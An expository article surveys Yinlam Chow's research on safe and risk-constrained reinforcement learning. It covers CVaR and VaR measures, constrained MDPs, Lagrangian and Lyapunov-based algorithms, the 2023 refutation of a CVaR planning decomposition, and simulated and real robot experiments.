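# Yinlam Chow's work on safe and risk-constrained reinforcement learning

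## Chow's career and three meanings of "safe"

Yinlam Chow is a machine-learning researcher at Google who works on reinforcement learning that limits harm. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, observes a cost or a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to do better over many decisions. The usual aim is the best average result. Chow studies what has to change when some outcomes are too bad to accept even when the average is good.

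In Chow's papers, "safe" has three mathematical meanings. A safe method may limit the worst outcomes, keep expected harm within a budget, or do no worse than the policy already in use. A policy can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

### Career and thesis

Chow received his PhD from Stanford's Institute for Computational and Mathematical Engineering in 2017. According to Google Research's profile page, *Yinlam Chow*, he worked at the start-up Osaro from 2016 to 2017 and at DeepMind from 2017 to 2019, and has been at Google Research since then. The last entry is probably out of date, because two papers give his affiliation as Google DeepMind and list Google Research separately for other authors. They are *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, December 2024) and *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues,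 November 2026), which is about how language models can summarise long histories.

Chow's thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Data-Driven Sequential Decision Making* (2017), which he wrote under the Stanford roboticist Marco Pavone, starts from the objection that a planner who minimises expected total cost ignores two kinds of uncertainty. The first, which he calls inherent uncertainty, is the randomness that remains even when the planner knows the probabilities. The second, model uncertainty, is error in the probabilities themselves. He handles both by choosing a suitable measure of risk and then finding an algorithm that can optimise it in reasonable time.

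Limiting variance, an obvious measure of risk, can lead a decision-maker to waste deliberately, as Chow shows with a small example. The first step of a task costs 0 or 10 with equal chance, and the second step costs 10 either way. The total is therefore 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the variance must be below 25, the decision-maker can comply by choosing a cost of 20 instead of 10 at the second step whenever the first step cost 0. The total is then always 20, and the variance is zero.

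Chow addresses this by working mostly with *coherent* risk measures, which satisfy four axioms from mathematical finance. One of these, monotonicity, is enough to rule out the wasteful plan, because if one plan costs no more than another in every possible outcome, its risk cannot be higher.

### The decision model

Nearly all this work uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice in which each action leads to a random next state and a cost or reward. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a cost c(x, a) for taking action a in state x, a probability P(x′|x, a) that this action leads to state x′, and a starting state x₀. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|x) of taking action a in state x.

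The value function V_π(x) is the total cost that the agent can expect from state x onward if it follows π until the episode ends. It obeys the Bellman equation:

V_π(x) = Σ_a π(a|x) · [ c(x, a) + Σ_x′ P(x′|x, a) · V_π(x′) ]

In words, the expected cost from the current state equals the expected cost of the next step plus the expected cost from wherever that step leads. Many of Chow's papers also multiply costs by another factor of γ, a number below 1, for each step into the future, so that earlier costs count for more. For the best policy, a minimum over actions replaces the average over actions. A planner can then solve a long problem one step at a time, and the best action depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. Much of the difficulty in Chow's field arises because this simplification works for expected totals but not necessarily for other objectives.

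A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a second cost, for harm. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the harm in a state as d(x). The expected total of ordinary cost under a policy is C_π(x₀), the expected total of harm is D_π(x₀), and the problem is:

minimise C_π(x₀) subject to D_π(x₀) ≤ d₀

where d₀ is the harm budget. A policy that meets the constraint is feasible. In this paper "safe" means feasible and nothing more, so everything depends on what the designer puts into d. The constraint has no bearing on a harm that the designer forgot to price.

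### Three safety problems

In *Safety in Sequential Decision Making*, a 2019 slide deck hosted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Chow sorts his work under three headings: safety with respect to a baseline, safety with respect to environment constraints, and robust and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning.

A baseline policy is an existing policy that a new one starts from or is compared with. The task here is to use existing data or a simulator to train a replacement offline that performs no worse. The best argument for this meaning of safety is that the person in charge has to specify very little. A firm that already runs an advertising system has records of what the system did and what it earned. The firm may not know how to measure harm, but it knows that it doesn't want a new policy to perform worse than the current one. Chow lists three versions of the problem. In the first, the designer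 has only logged data and needs off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would perform from data recorded under a different one. In the second, the designer has an imperfect simulator and wants a guarantee that also holds on the real system. In the third, apprenticeship learning, the designer has an expert to imitate but no stated reward, and Chow makes the imitator more cautious than the expert.

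Environment constraints are limits that come with the task. Chow's examples are collision avoidance, speed and fuel limits, traffic rules, overheating, guaranteed quality of service, and the satisfaction of people using a recommender system. The argument for treating these as separate constraints is that they should not be traded for gains elsewhere. A designer who includes harm in the main objective must decide how to weigh, for example, collisions against fuel, and the agent will then accept a collision if it saves enough fuel. A separate constraint limits the harm directly, so the designer does not have to choose that weighting.

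The CMDP also applies its limit to the whole episode rather than to single actions, which Chow and colleagues argue is more natural in robot motion planning, resource allocation and finance. Such a limit covers two common requirements. If entering a forbidden region counts as one unit of harm and ends the episode, D_π(x₀) is the probability of ever entering it. If each step spent in a hot or worn-out condition counts as one unit, D_π(x₀) is the expected time spent in that condition, which suits data-centre maintenance.

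Chow marked the third heading, robust and risk-sensitive learning, "skip here" in the slides, but it is the main subject of his thesis. Such learning addresses the problem that an expected total can look acceptable even when a rare catastrophe is possible. The constraints just described do not solve this problem, because D_π(x₀) is itself an average.

### Measuring the tail

Two measures of the bad tail recur in his papers. Let Z be the total harm in an episode and let α be the worst fraction of outcomes, for example 5%. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the threshold that separates the worst fraction α from the rest:

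VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. The formula that Chow uses in the thesis looks less direct:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + (1/α) · E[max(Z − w, 0)] }

The number w acts as a trial threshold. The formula adds to it the average excess above it, scaled up by 1/α, and the minimum falls where w equals the VaR. The advantage of this form is practical, since an algorithm can adjust w and the policy together without first working out where the tail begins. (Conventions differ between his papers. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use α for the confidence level, so that 0.95 in their formula corresponds to 0.05 here.)

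Engineers can read a limit on VaR as a limit on the probability of exceeding some level of harm, which makes sense when failure is a single well-defined event, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. But unlike CVaR, VaR is not coherent and does not account for how severe the harm is beyond that level.

CVaR also equals the worst expected harm that an adversary could produce by reweighting the probabilities of the outcomes, if the adversary may multiply each probability by at most 1/α and must keep the total at 1. So a planner who guards against the worst 5% of outcomes also guards against a model that understates the probability of bad outcomes by up to a factor of 20. This equivalence explains why Chow puts "robust" and "risk-sensitive" under one heading.

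### A worked example

A policy that does no harm in 99% of episodes and 500 units of harm in the remaining 1% has an expected harm of 0.01 × 500 = 5. It therefore meets a budget of d₀ = 5 exactly and counts as safe in the CMDP sense.

The worst 5% of its episodes consist of the 1% that go wrong and another 4% in which nothing happens. Their average is (1 × 500 + 4 × 0) / 5 = 100, twenty times the budget. The formula gives the same result. VaR at 5% is 0 because 99% of episodes do no harm, and with w = 0 the CVaR is 0 + 20 × 5 = 100. The adversary also gets 100, by raising the chance of disaster from 1% to 20%, which gives 0.2 × 500 = 100.

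Two other policies with the same expected harm help to show what each measure can detect.

| Policy | Expected harm | VaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 units in 1% of episodes | 5 | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| 5 units in every episode | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 50,000 units in 0.01% of episodes | 5 | 0 | 100 | 500 |

The budget treats all three alike. VaR ranks the steady policy worst, which someone who fears disasters would not want. CVaR ranks it best but gives the other two the same score, although one disaster is a hundred times larger than the other. CVaR is still an average, though over fewer episodes, so it obscures events much rarer than α. A designer worried about one-in-ten-thousand events has to set α near that level, and then needs a great many episodes to see even one.

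Whether the first policy passes the baseline test depends on the policy it replaces. The new policy averages 5 units of harm per episode, so it passes against an old policy that did 500 units in 2% of episodes, an average of 10, and fails against one that did 3 units every time. It also passes against an old policy that did 6 units every time, even though it introduces a disaster that never happened before. If "performance" means only revenue or fuel, the test does not measure harm at all.

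These meanings can be combined. Chow and colleagues keep the form of the CMDP but limit the CVaR of the harm instead of its expectation. This would rule out the first policy for any limit below 100. In his thesis, Chow recommends such constraints for engineering problems such as motion planning, where safety is a requirement. For portfolios and online marketing, where the aim is to earn money without large swings, he recommends putting a risk measure in the objective. He also conjectures that a well-chosen risk measure could make his risk-sensitive algorithms guarantee improvement on a baseline, but leaves this for future work.

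### What Chow has said about safety

His public remarks concern near-term machines and services. The 2018 paper opens with a robot that should avoid actions that irrevocably harm its hardware, and a recommender system that must not show people harmful or offensive items. He and his co-authors particularly stress safety during training. In the follow-up, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), they call it "absolutely crucial" that an agent keep to safe policies both during training and at convergence, when learning settles down. If an agent learns by trial and error on a physical robot, a method that becomes safe only at the end of training may have broken the robot by then.

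Chow is also fairly open about the limits of his method. In the slides, he puts an asterisk on the claim to "guarantee" safety during training, then lists two limitations. The method is provably optimal only under restricted conditions, and the theory covers MDPs that a computer can solve exactly but not function approximation, in which a neural network or similar model estimates the values because there are too many states to list. The second limitation is a large one, since almost any robot or recommender system of practical interest needs function approximation.

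A web search turns up no public statement by Chow on long-term AI risk or on AI governance.

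## Limiting the worst outcomes

Several of Chow's papers from 2014 onward include the worst part of the distribution of outcomes in the optimization problem. Some of their algorithms run a policy many times and adjust it until its worst episodes are acceptable. These algorithms are slow and find only local optima, but their theory still holds. A planning method from 2015 was supposed to find the best possible policy for every level of risk at once, but that claim turned out in 2023 to be false.

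### Adjusting a policy until its tail is acceptable

Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) developed the first of these algorithms in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, for an objective that combines average cost with CVaR. Chow and colleagues then made CVaR a constraint in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2018). Their basic method is a policy gradient, which describes the policy by a list of adjustable numbers θ, runs the policy, and shifts θ to make low-cost episodes more likely and high-cost ones less likely.

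Let Z_θ be the total harm in an episode under policy θ, and let b be the limit on its tail. The problem is:

minimise C_θ(x₀) subject to CVaR_α(Z_θ) ≤ b

The paper solves this with the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into a penalty whose weight λ rises while the policy violates it. Putting the trial-threshold formula for CVaR into the penalty gives a single function of three unknowns:

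L(w, θ, λ) = C_θ(x₀) + λ · ( w + (1/α) · E[max(Z_θ − w, 0)] − b )

The algorithm lowers L by adjusting the threshold w and the policy θ, and raises it by adjusting λ. In each round, it runs the current policy for N episodes and then makes three updates.

1. The threshold w goes up if more than a fraction α of the episodes did at least w units of harm, and down if fewer did. It settles at the VaR.
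2. The policy update gives each episode a score, which is its ordinary cost plus, if its harm Z exceeded w, a penalty of (λ/α) · (Z − w). It then shifts θ to make high-scoring episodes less likely. With α at 5% and λ at 1, a unit of harm beyond the threshold counts 20 times as much as a unit of ordinary cost.
3. The weight λ rises if the estimated CVaR is above b and falls if it is below, but never drops under zero.

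The right threshold depends on the policy, and the right policy depends on λ, so Chow and colleagues update the three at different speeds. All the step sizes shrink over time, but those for λ shrink fastest and those for the threshold w slowest. The threshold then settles before the policy has moved much, and the policy settles before λ has moved much, so the convergence proof can treat one unknown at a time.

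The proof shows that θ converges, with probability 1, to a locally optimal policy. No small change to such a policy would lower its cost without breaking the constraint, but a very different policy might be much better. The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many rounds, and the policies along the way can break the constraint. The proof also assumes that some policy stays strictly below the constraint's limit.

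The same paper also handles limits on VaR, which it calls chance constraints. These require the probability of harm reaching some level z to stay below a set figure. The algorithm is simpler because it no longer needs w, and every episode that reaches z receives the same penalty λ, however far it goes beyond z.

Learning from whole episodes makes the estimates noisy, especially when episodes are long. Chow and colleagues also give actor-critic versions, which learn a value function alongside the policy and can update after every step. For these, they add a number to the state that records how much more harm the episode can do before it reaches w. They need it because a robot that has already done a lot of damage may need to act differently from one in the same place that has done none. With this number in the state, the penalised problem becomes an ordinary MDP and the Bellman equation applies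 again. The convergence proof for these versions is weaker in practice because it assumes that the data come from a particular discounted distribution, not simply from running the policy. Chow and colleagues leave the realistic case to future work.

### The purchasing and advertising experiments

Chow and colleagues first tested the algorithms on a buyer who must buy an item within 20 steps. The price starts at 1, and at each step it doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. Waiting costs 0.1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.95. One version of the constraint limited the average total cost of the worst 5% of episodes (the CVaR) to 3, while the other allowed at most 5% of episodes to reach a total cost of 3. They trained on 500,000 sample episodes and ran each finished policy 10,000 times.

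| Algorithm | Constraint | Average cost | VaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | none | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient | chance | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic | none | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic | chance | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

The CVaR constraint cut the tail cost by more than half for the policy gradient, but raised the average cost by 70%. For the actor-critic, it cut the tail cost by a third and raised the average by 21%. The last row shows the weakness of VaR. That policy satisfies its chance constraint, yet its worst 5% of episodes have higher costs than those of the unconstrained actor-critic.

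The policy gradient with the CVaR constraint also stopped at 2.0 when the limit allowed 3, which Chow and colleagues attribute to local optimality. The policies may be further from optimal than this suggests. Any purchase costs at least 5 under the printed cost rule, which is inconsistent with the reported averages below 2, so the 5 is presumably a cap on the price. If so, a buyer who accepts the opening price always pays exactly 1, which beats all six policies on both average cost and risk. The experiment is better evidence that the constraint changes the tail of the cost distribution than that the algorithms find good policies.

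The second test used an Adobe advertising simulator trained on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. At each of 15 steps, the agent saw 31 features of a user, chose one of four classes of advertisement, and received a reward of 1 for a click. It aimed to maximise average clicks per user while keeping the tail average at or above 0.12. With the constraint, the policy gradient's average fell from 0.396 to 0.287 and its tail average rose from 0.037 to 0.126. The actor-critic's average fell from 0.581 to 0.253 and its tail average rose from 0 to 0.137.

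The paper presents this as a guarantee on worst-case revenue, but its tail figures fit an average over everyone except the *best* 5% of users. They cannot be averages over the worst 5%, because for that group to average more than zero, over 95% of users would have to click at least once, which would put the overall average above 0.7. If the figures do leave out only the best 5%, the unconstrained actor-critic got all its clicks from about one user in 20, and the constraint spread clicks across more users but lost over half of the total. A business might want that, but it protects against rare bad outcomes much less than a worst-case guarantee would.

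Both tests needed many episodes, partly because only the worst fraction α contributes to the tail penalty. Chow and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which simulates bad episodes more often than they would occur and corrects for this afterwards. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) instead replaces part of the CVaR objective with the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. This average equals CVaR, and an algorithm can optimise it using all of its data.

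### CVaR as protection against a wrong model

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) took a different approach in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. They started from the equivalence between optimizing CVaR and planning against an adversary who reweights outcomes. In a sequential problem, transition probabilities are the natural thing to get wrong, so they asked what happens if the adversary can distort them at every step.

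The adversary may multiply each transition probability by some factor, as long as the probabilities out of each state still add up to 1 and the product of the factors along any complete trajectory is at most 1/α. The paper's first result is that the worst expected cost under such distortions equals CVaR_α of the cost in the undistorted model. This is because a trajectory's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so the distortion multiplies it by the product of the factors. The limit of 1/α on that product is the same limit that defines CVaR_α.

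With α at 5%, the budget is 20. The adversary could make one transition 20 times as likely, or two transitions on the same trajectory 4 and 5 times as likely, but it could not make both 20 times as likely. This makes CVaR less pessimistic than the usual robust MDP, in which the worst can happen at every step. However, CVaR does not guard against events that the model gives zero probability, because the adversary can only multiply probabilities.

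### Planning over states and risk levels

The second half of the paper uses this adversary to plan. Chow and colleagues add a running risk level y to the state, which starts at α. V(x, y) is meant to be the lowest achievable CVaR at level y from state x onward, and it obeys a modified Bellman equation:

V(x, y) = min over a of { c(x, a) + γ · max over ξ of Σ_x′ P(x′|x, a) · ξ(x′) · V(x′, y · ξ(x′)) }

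Here ξ(x′) is the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of moving to x′. It lies between 0 and 1/y, and the distorted probabilities must add up to 1. If the risk level y is 0.25, the adversary has a budget of 4. Doubling the chance of reaching x′ halves the budget to 2 and raises the risk level to 0.5 from x′ onward. At a risk level of 1, the adversary can no longer change the probabilities, so only the expected cost matters.

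Value iteration starts from a guess for V and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Since y can take any value between 0 and 1, the algorithm computes V at a limited number of levels of y and interpolates between them. The paper proves a bound on the interpolation error and claims to give the first algorithm that computes globally optimal policies for non-trivial problems of this kind. A single run was supposed to yield the optimal policy for every starting state and every α.

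Chow and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle crossing a 64 × 53 grid with 80 obstacles. Each move had a cost of 1 and went in a random direction with probability 0.05. A collision had a cost of 40 and ended the run. They planned on one map and tested on 20 altered maps, where each obstacle had shifted by one cell with probability 0.5. Over 400 runs, the policy that minimised expected cost failed more than 120 times, while the policy for α = 0.11 failed 5 times. The cost of the α = 0.11 policy's successful runs was only 4% higher.

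The result is impressive, but the theorem does not quite explain it. The original map gives zero probability to a collision in an empty cell, so the adversary cannot move an obstacle there. The cautious policy presumably still worked because it kept its distance from obstacles in general.

### The refutation

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the 2015 planning method can give the wrong answer however finely it divides the risk levels. The error comes from Chow and colleagues' assumption that the order of two choices made no difference. CVaR takes a policy as given and then finds the worst reweighting of its outcomes, whereas the modified Bellman equation fixes the reweighting of the next state before the agent chooses its action there.

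Hau and colleagues work with rewards, so CVaR is now the average of the lowest fraction α of rewards, and higher is better. The counterexample has one decision and a risk level α of 0.5. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with probability 0.5 each. In state 2, it receives a reward of 10. In state 1, it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

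If the agent always takes the sure 0, half of its outcomes are 0 and half are 10, so the worst half averages 0. If it always gambles, it gets −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The worst half is then all the −50s and some of the 10s, which average (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0.

The decomposition gives 4 because the adversary can set the probability of state 1 and use the rest of its budget against the gamble.

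| Adversary's probability of state 1 | Value of the gamble | Value of the sure 0 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

An agent that must commit to a policy gets the lowest figure in that policy's column, −14 or 0, so it picks the sure 0. The decomposition instead takes the lowest figure in the last column. It assumes that if the adversary made state 1 certain, the agent would switch to the gamble and collect 40. No real agent can do this, because the adversary is only a way of calculating CVaR, so there is no distortion for the agent to respond to.

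Choosing second is never a disadvantage, so any error makes the method underestimate the risk. It can also select the wrong policy. In another example by Hau and colleagues, again at α = 0.5, the method estimates a CVaR of 100 for an action whose true CVaR is 0, and picks it over one with a true CVaR of 50. They show that the loss can be arbitrarily large and that such failures can occur at any α between 0 and 1. They say the finding also overturns claimed or conjectured optimality results in five later papers and affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles.

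Much of this research remains valid. The decomposition correctly evaluates a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the running risk level, which is all that its originators, Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler, had claimed. Hau and colleagues suggest that this is why the mistake went unnoticed. The 2014 and 2018 algorithms are unaffected because they track accumulated cost and never make the invalid swap. The equivalence between CVaR and model error does not depend on the swap either, and the grid results are still valid measurements of how those policies performed. A similar decomposition works for VaR because the calculation involves two maximisations, which can be done in either order.

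Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, Chow's co-author on the 2014 paper, helped find the error, and the acknowledgements thank Chow for comments that "inspired this paper's topic and results".

### Why one policy cannot serve every level of risk

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to value iteration's policies, whose actions depend on the running risk level. In the example where the method's estimate is 100, its policy for state 1 takes one action if the risk level is above 0.5 and another if it is 0.5 or below. The level stays at 0.5, so the agent takes the second action. The worst half of its actual outcomes come from the episodes that pass through state 1. To count them properly, the adversary must double the probability of that state, which raises the risk level there to 1. But at level 1 the policy prescribes the first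 action, which the agent never took, so the calculation misses the agent's actual worst outcomes.

Godbout and Durand then use the same example to show that the promised single policy for every α is not possible. Starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 each require a different action in state 1, but all three lead to a running risk level of 0.5 on arrival there. A deterministic policy that sees only the state and that level can choose just one of the three actions. This holds for any algorithm, so a better form of value iteration would not help. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

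*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives planners another way to find a policy with near-optimal CVaR, replacing the 2015 method rather than repairing it. The new method adds a running total to the state, much like the 2014 algorithm, and plans with the whole distribution of returns instead of its average. It then searches over starting values of the total to find a policy whose CVaR is as close to the best as desired.

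### Other risk measures and imitation learning

CVaR is hard to plan with partly because it is time-inconsistent, meaning that a plan that is best at the start may no longer look best halfway through. Chow and Pavone avoid this in *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (2014) by reapplying a risk measure at each step. Their controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. They prove that it stabilises linear systems with uncertain dynamics.

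Tamar, Chow and colleagues extended policy gradients from CVaR to all coherent risk measures in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015). Their algorithm samples episodes, solves a convex optimisation problem to find the worst permitted reweighting of them, and updates the policy with the reweighted episodes. They also give an actor-critic version for risk measures applied step by step.

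*A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (2018), by Xie, Chow and others, returns to variance as the measure of risk, even though limiting variance can encourage wasteful behaviour. Earlier methods, like the CVaR algorithm, needed several updates running at carefully tuned speeds, and their guarantees held only in the limit. Xie and colleagues rewrite the objective with an extra variable, which removes the need for separate speeds and lets them obtain error bounds for a finite number of samples.

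In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018), Lacotte, Chow and colleagues train an agent to copy an expert whose costs it does not know. Ordinary imitation learning aims only to match the expert's average performance, but their method requires the agent to do at least as well as the expert on a measure that includes CVaR. They test two versions of the method on simulated control tasks.

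## Keeping harm within a budget and doing no worse than a baseline

The Lagrangian method, which Chow used to limit CVaR, can also keep expected harm within a budget, but again the policy may break the constraint many times during training. In two papers from 2018 and 2019, Chow and his co-authors instead start from a policy that already meets the budget and allow only changes that keep it there. In theory, every policy during training then stays within the budget, but when the method was used with neural networks, some policies exceeded it, both in their own robot simulations and in an independent test.

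### Why the Lagrangian method is unsafe during training

The penalty weight λ changes in response to harm the policy is already doing. If λ starts too low, the policy breaks the constraint until λ rises enough, and if it starts too high, the policy becomes overly cautious. Chow and colleagues add that the method has no general guarantee on how fast it converges and can be numerically unstable.

Newer tests gave similar results. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the Lagrangian method violated the constraint significantly on an obstacle-avoidance task, whether λ started at 0 or at 4. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the method's violation rate during training ranged from 47% to 90% on four simulated car tasks. With that paper's improved way of adjusting λ, the rates were still 21% to 50%.

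### A harm check for every state

Control engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system is stable. In Chow's version, a Lyapunov function L(x) is an upper bound on the harm still to come from state x. It is zero once the episode ends, and it must meet two conditions:

T_{π,d}[L](x) = d(x) + Σ_a π(a|x) · Σ_x′ P(x′|x, a) · L(x′) ≤ L(x) in every state x

L(x₀) ≤ d₀

The first condition requires L(x) to be at least the harm in the current state plus the expected value of L in the next one. Any policy π that meets both conditions is feasible. At x₀, the first condition means that L(x₀) is at least d(x₀) plus the expected value of L(x₁). The same condition holds at x₁, so L(x₀) is also at least the expected harm of the first two steps plus the expected value of L(x₂). L is zero when the episode ends, so repeating this argument until then shows that L(x₀) is at least the expected total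 harm, D_π(x₀). Therefore D_π(x₀) ≤ L(x₀) ≤ d₀.

The designer still has to find a suitable L. Chow and colleagues build one from a feasible baseline policy π_B, which the designer can obtain by training a policy only to minimise harm. The baseline's own expected future harm would serve as L, but it leaves no room for extra harm in any state, even if the baseline uses little of the budget. They therefore add an allowance ε to the harm of each step. The total allowance that the baseline expects to collect in an episode must not exceed its unused budget. If ε is the same in every state, the largest permissible value is:

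ε = (d₀ − D_πB(x₀)) / (expected number of steps under π_B)

A new policy then has to pass one check in each state:

Σ_a [π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)] · Q_L(x, a) ≤ ε

Here Q_L(x, a) is the harm plus allowances that the baseline would accumulate from state x onward if its first action were a.

Chow and colleagues first pose the choice of allowances as a linear program that maximises their sum over all states. Its solution puts the whole allowance on the state that the baseline visits least, where it is unlikely to be of much use. Their learning algorithms instead split the allowance equally among the states.

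### An example with a budget of 5

Suppose the budget is 5 and the baseline averages 2 units of harm and 30 steps per episode. The unused budget is 3, so the allowance is 3/30 = 0.1 per step.

In some state, the baseline always takes the same action. A riskier action would save fuel but add 0.5 to expected harm. Taking the riskier action with probability p adds 0.5p to expected harm. This increase must not exceed 0.1, so p can be at most 0.2.

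The check also accounts for the length of the episode. Each extra step adds 0.1 to the allowance, and if the check didn't offset this, a policy could be allowed more harm by taking longer. The table gives the limit for several actions, each compared with the baseline's action.

| Change in expected harm | Change in expected steps | Change in Q_L | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
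| +0.3 | +2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0 | +10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| +0.3 | −3 | 0 | 1 |

After the update, the new policy becomes the baseline and the algorithm recalculates the allowance. If the new policy does 4.4 units of harm in 20 steps, the next allowance is 0.6/20 = 0.03.

### What the proof covers

Chow and colleagues call this procedure safe policy iteration. They prove that if the first policy is feasible, every later one is too, and that no update raises the expected cost from any state. Feasible means within budget on average, so a feasible policy can still lead to disaster on rare occasions. A variant called safe value iteration also keeps every policy feasible, but they do not prove that its cost falls with every update.

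Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best feasible policy. Once a policy has used the whole budget, the allowance is zero, and an update cannot increase harm in one state and offset it by reducing harm in another. The policy can therefore get stuck taking risks in the wrong states.

The optimality theorem avoids this by assuming that the baseline is already close to the optimum. The assumption limits how much probability would have to be moved between actions, in any state, to turn the baseline into the optimal policy. This limit is very strict. For episodes of up to 200 steps, with at most one unit of harm per step and a budget of 5, it is at most 5/(2 × 200²), or about 0.00006. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify, because that requires a good estimate of how far the baseline is from the optimal policy.

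### The grid-world tests

The first tests used a 25 × 25 grid with a start in one corner and a goal on the opposite side. Each move carried a penalty of 1, reaching the goal earned 1,000, and each step on an obstacle counted as one unit of harm. Moves went to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.05. The harm budget was 5, episodes lasted at most 200 steps, and the share of cells with obstacles ranged from 0 to 0.5. Chow and colleagues averaged the results over 20 trials.

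They first gave the planners full knowledge of the grid and compared safe policy iteration and safe value iteration with three kinds of existing method:

- Surrogate methods replace the budget with a stricter rule that is easier to enforce. One of them divides the budget by the maximum number of steps, which here allows an expected harm of only 0.025 per step. These methods always produced feasible policies, but hardly improved on the cautious baseline.
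- The Lagrangian method came close to the optimum in most settings, but began to break the constraint as obstacles became more common.
- The dual linear program finds the exact optimum by calculating how often the agent should take each action in each state. It is slow on large problems and needs a known model.

Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration were both feasible at every obstacle density. Policy iteration performed well throughout, but value iteration's performance fell as density rose. On a larger 60 × 60 grid, the reported times per iteration imply totals of about 1,500 seconds for policy iteration and 5,000 for value iteration, compared with over 9,500 for the dual linear program, which, unlike the other two, guarantees the optimum.

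In a second set of tests, neural networks had to learn the task without a model, from either the agent's position or an image of the grid. The starting policy was random, so it did not necessarily satisfy the constraint. Once the Lyapunov versions found a safe policy, they stayed safe for the rest of training. The Lagrangian versions often earned less reward and broke the constraint more, even after an extensive search for a good λ.

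### From grids to robots

A robot's speed, steering angle and sensor readings vary continuously, so an algorithm cannot check every state and action. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* presents two methods for handling this problem.

Parameter projection looks for a small change to the policy network's parameters θ that lowers cost and still satisfies the Lyapunov condition on average over sampled states. Too much harm in one state can therefore be offset by less harm in another. With an equal allowance, the result is almost the same as constrained policy optimization (CPO), a method that Joshua Achiam and others published in 2017.

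Action projection keeps a separate check for each state. It adds a final layer to the network that takes the proposed action and changes it as little as possible to pass the check. Let g be the rate at which estimated harm rises as the action changes. With a single constraint, the corrected action is:

a = π_θ(x) − λ · g, where λ = max(0, [g · (π_θ(x) − π_B(x)) − ε] / (g · g))

(The paper prints a plus sign before λ, which would push the action further in the harmful direction.) For example, suppose the baseline drives at speed 1, the network outputs 1.5, harm rises by 2 per unit of speed, and the allowance is 0.1. The network's speed would add 1 unit of harm, 0.9 more than allowed. The layer therefore sets λ to 0.9/4 = 0.225 and cuts the speed to 1.5 − 0.45 = 1.05, which adds exactly 0.1.

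Both methods rely on linear approximations and on a neural network's estimate of harm. If the estimate is wrong, the layer can allow a harmful action, so Chow says in his slides that the theory does not justify using the method with function approximation. The 2019 algorithms include an update rule that reduces harm when such errors cause violations.

Chow and colleagues tested both methods in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The robots' tasks included running under a speed limit and collecting objects while avoiding bombs. The Lyapunov methods quickly brought harm below the limit, while with the Lagrangian method it hovered around the limit. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and broke the constraint less.

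Chow and colleagues made the comparison with CPO indirectly, using their own parameter projection as a stand-in. The stand-in lacked one of CPO's safety features, the line search, which according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks each proposed update against the estimated constraint before accepting it.

They then trained a simulated robot to reach goals 5 to 10 metres away, with a budget for the total impact energy of collisions. The Lyapunov methods reached the goal within the budget more often than the Lagrangian and unconstrained methods, and also did better in a larger building with goals up to 15 metres away. However, every method finished training with average harm above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation error, randomness and an overly strict limit.

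Finally, they tested an action-projection policy on a real Fetch robot in an office. The robot travelled 500 metres over five repetitions of 12 tasks, through narrow corridors and around people. It avoided fixed and moving obstacles, and sometimes stopped when it could not find a clear path. Unlike in simulation, it also wobbled, probably because its wheels slipped. The trial is encouraging, but it had no comparison policy and did not test whether the robot could *learn* safely in the real world.

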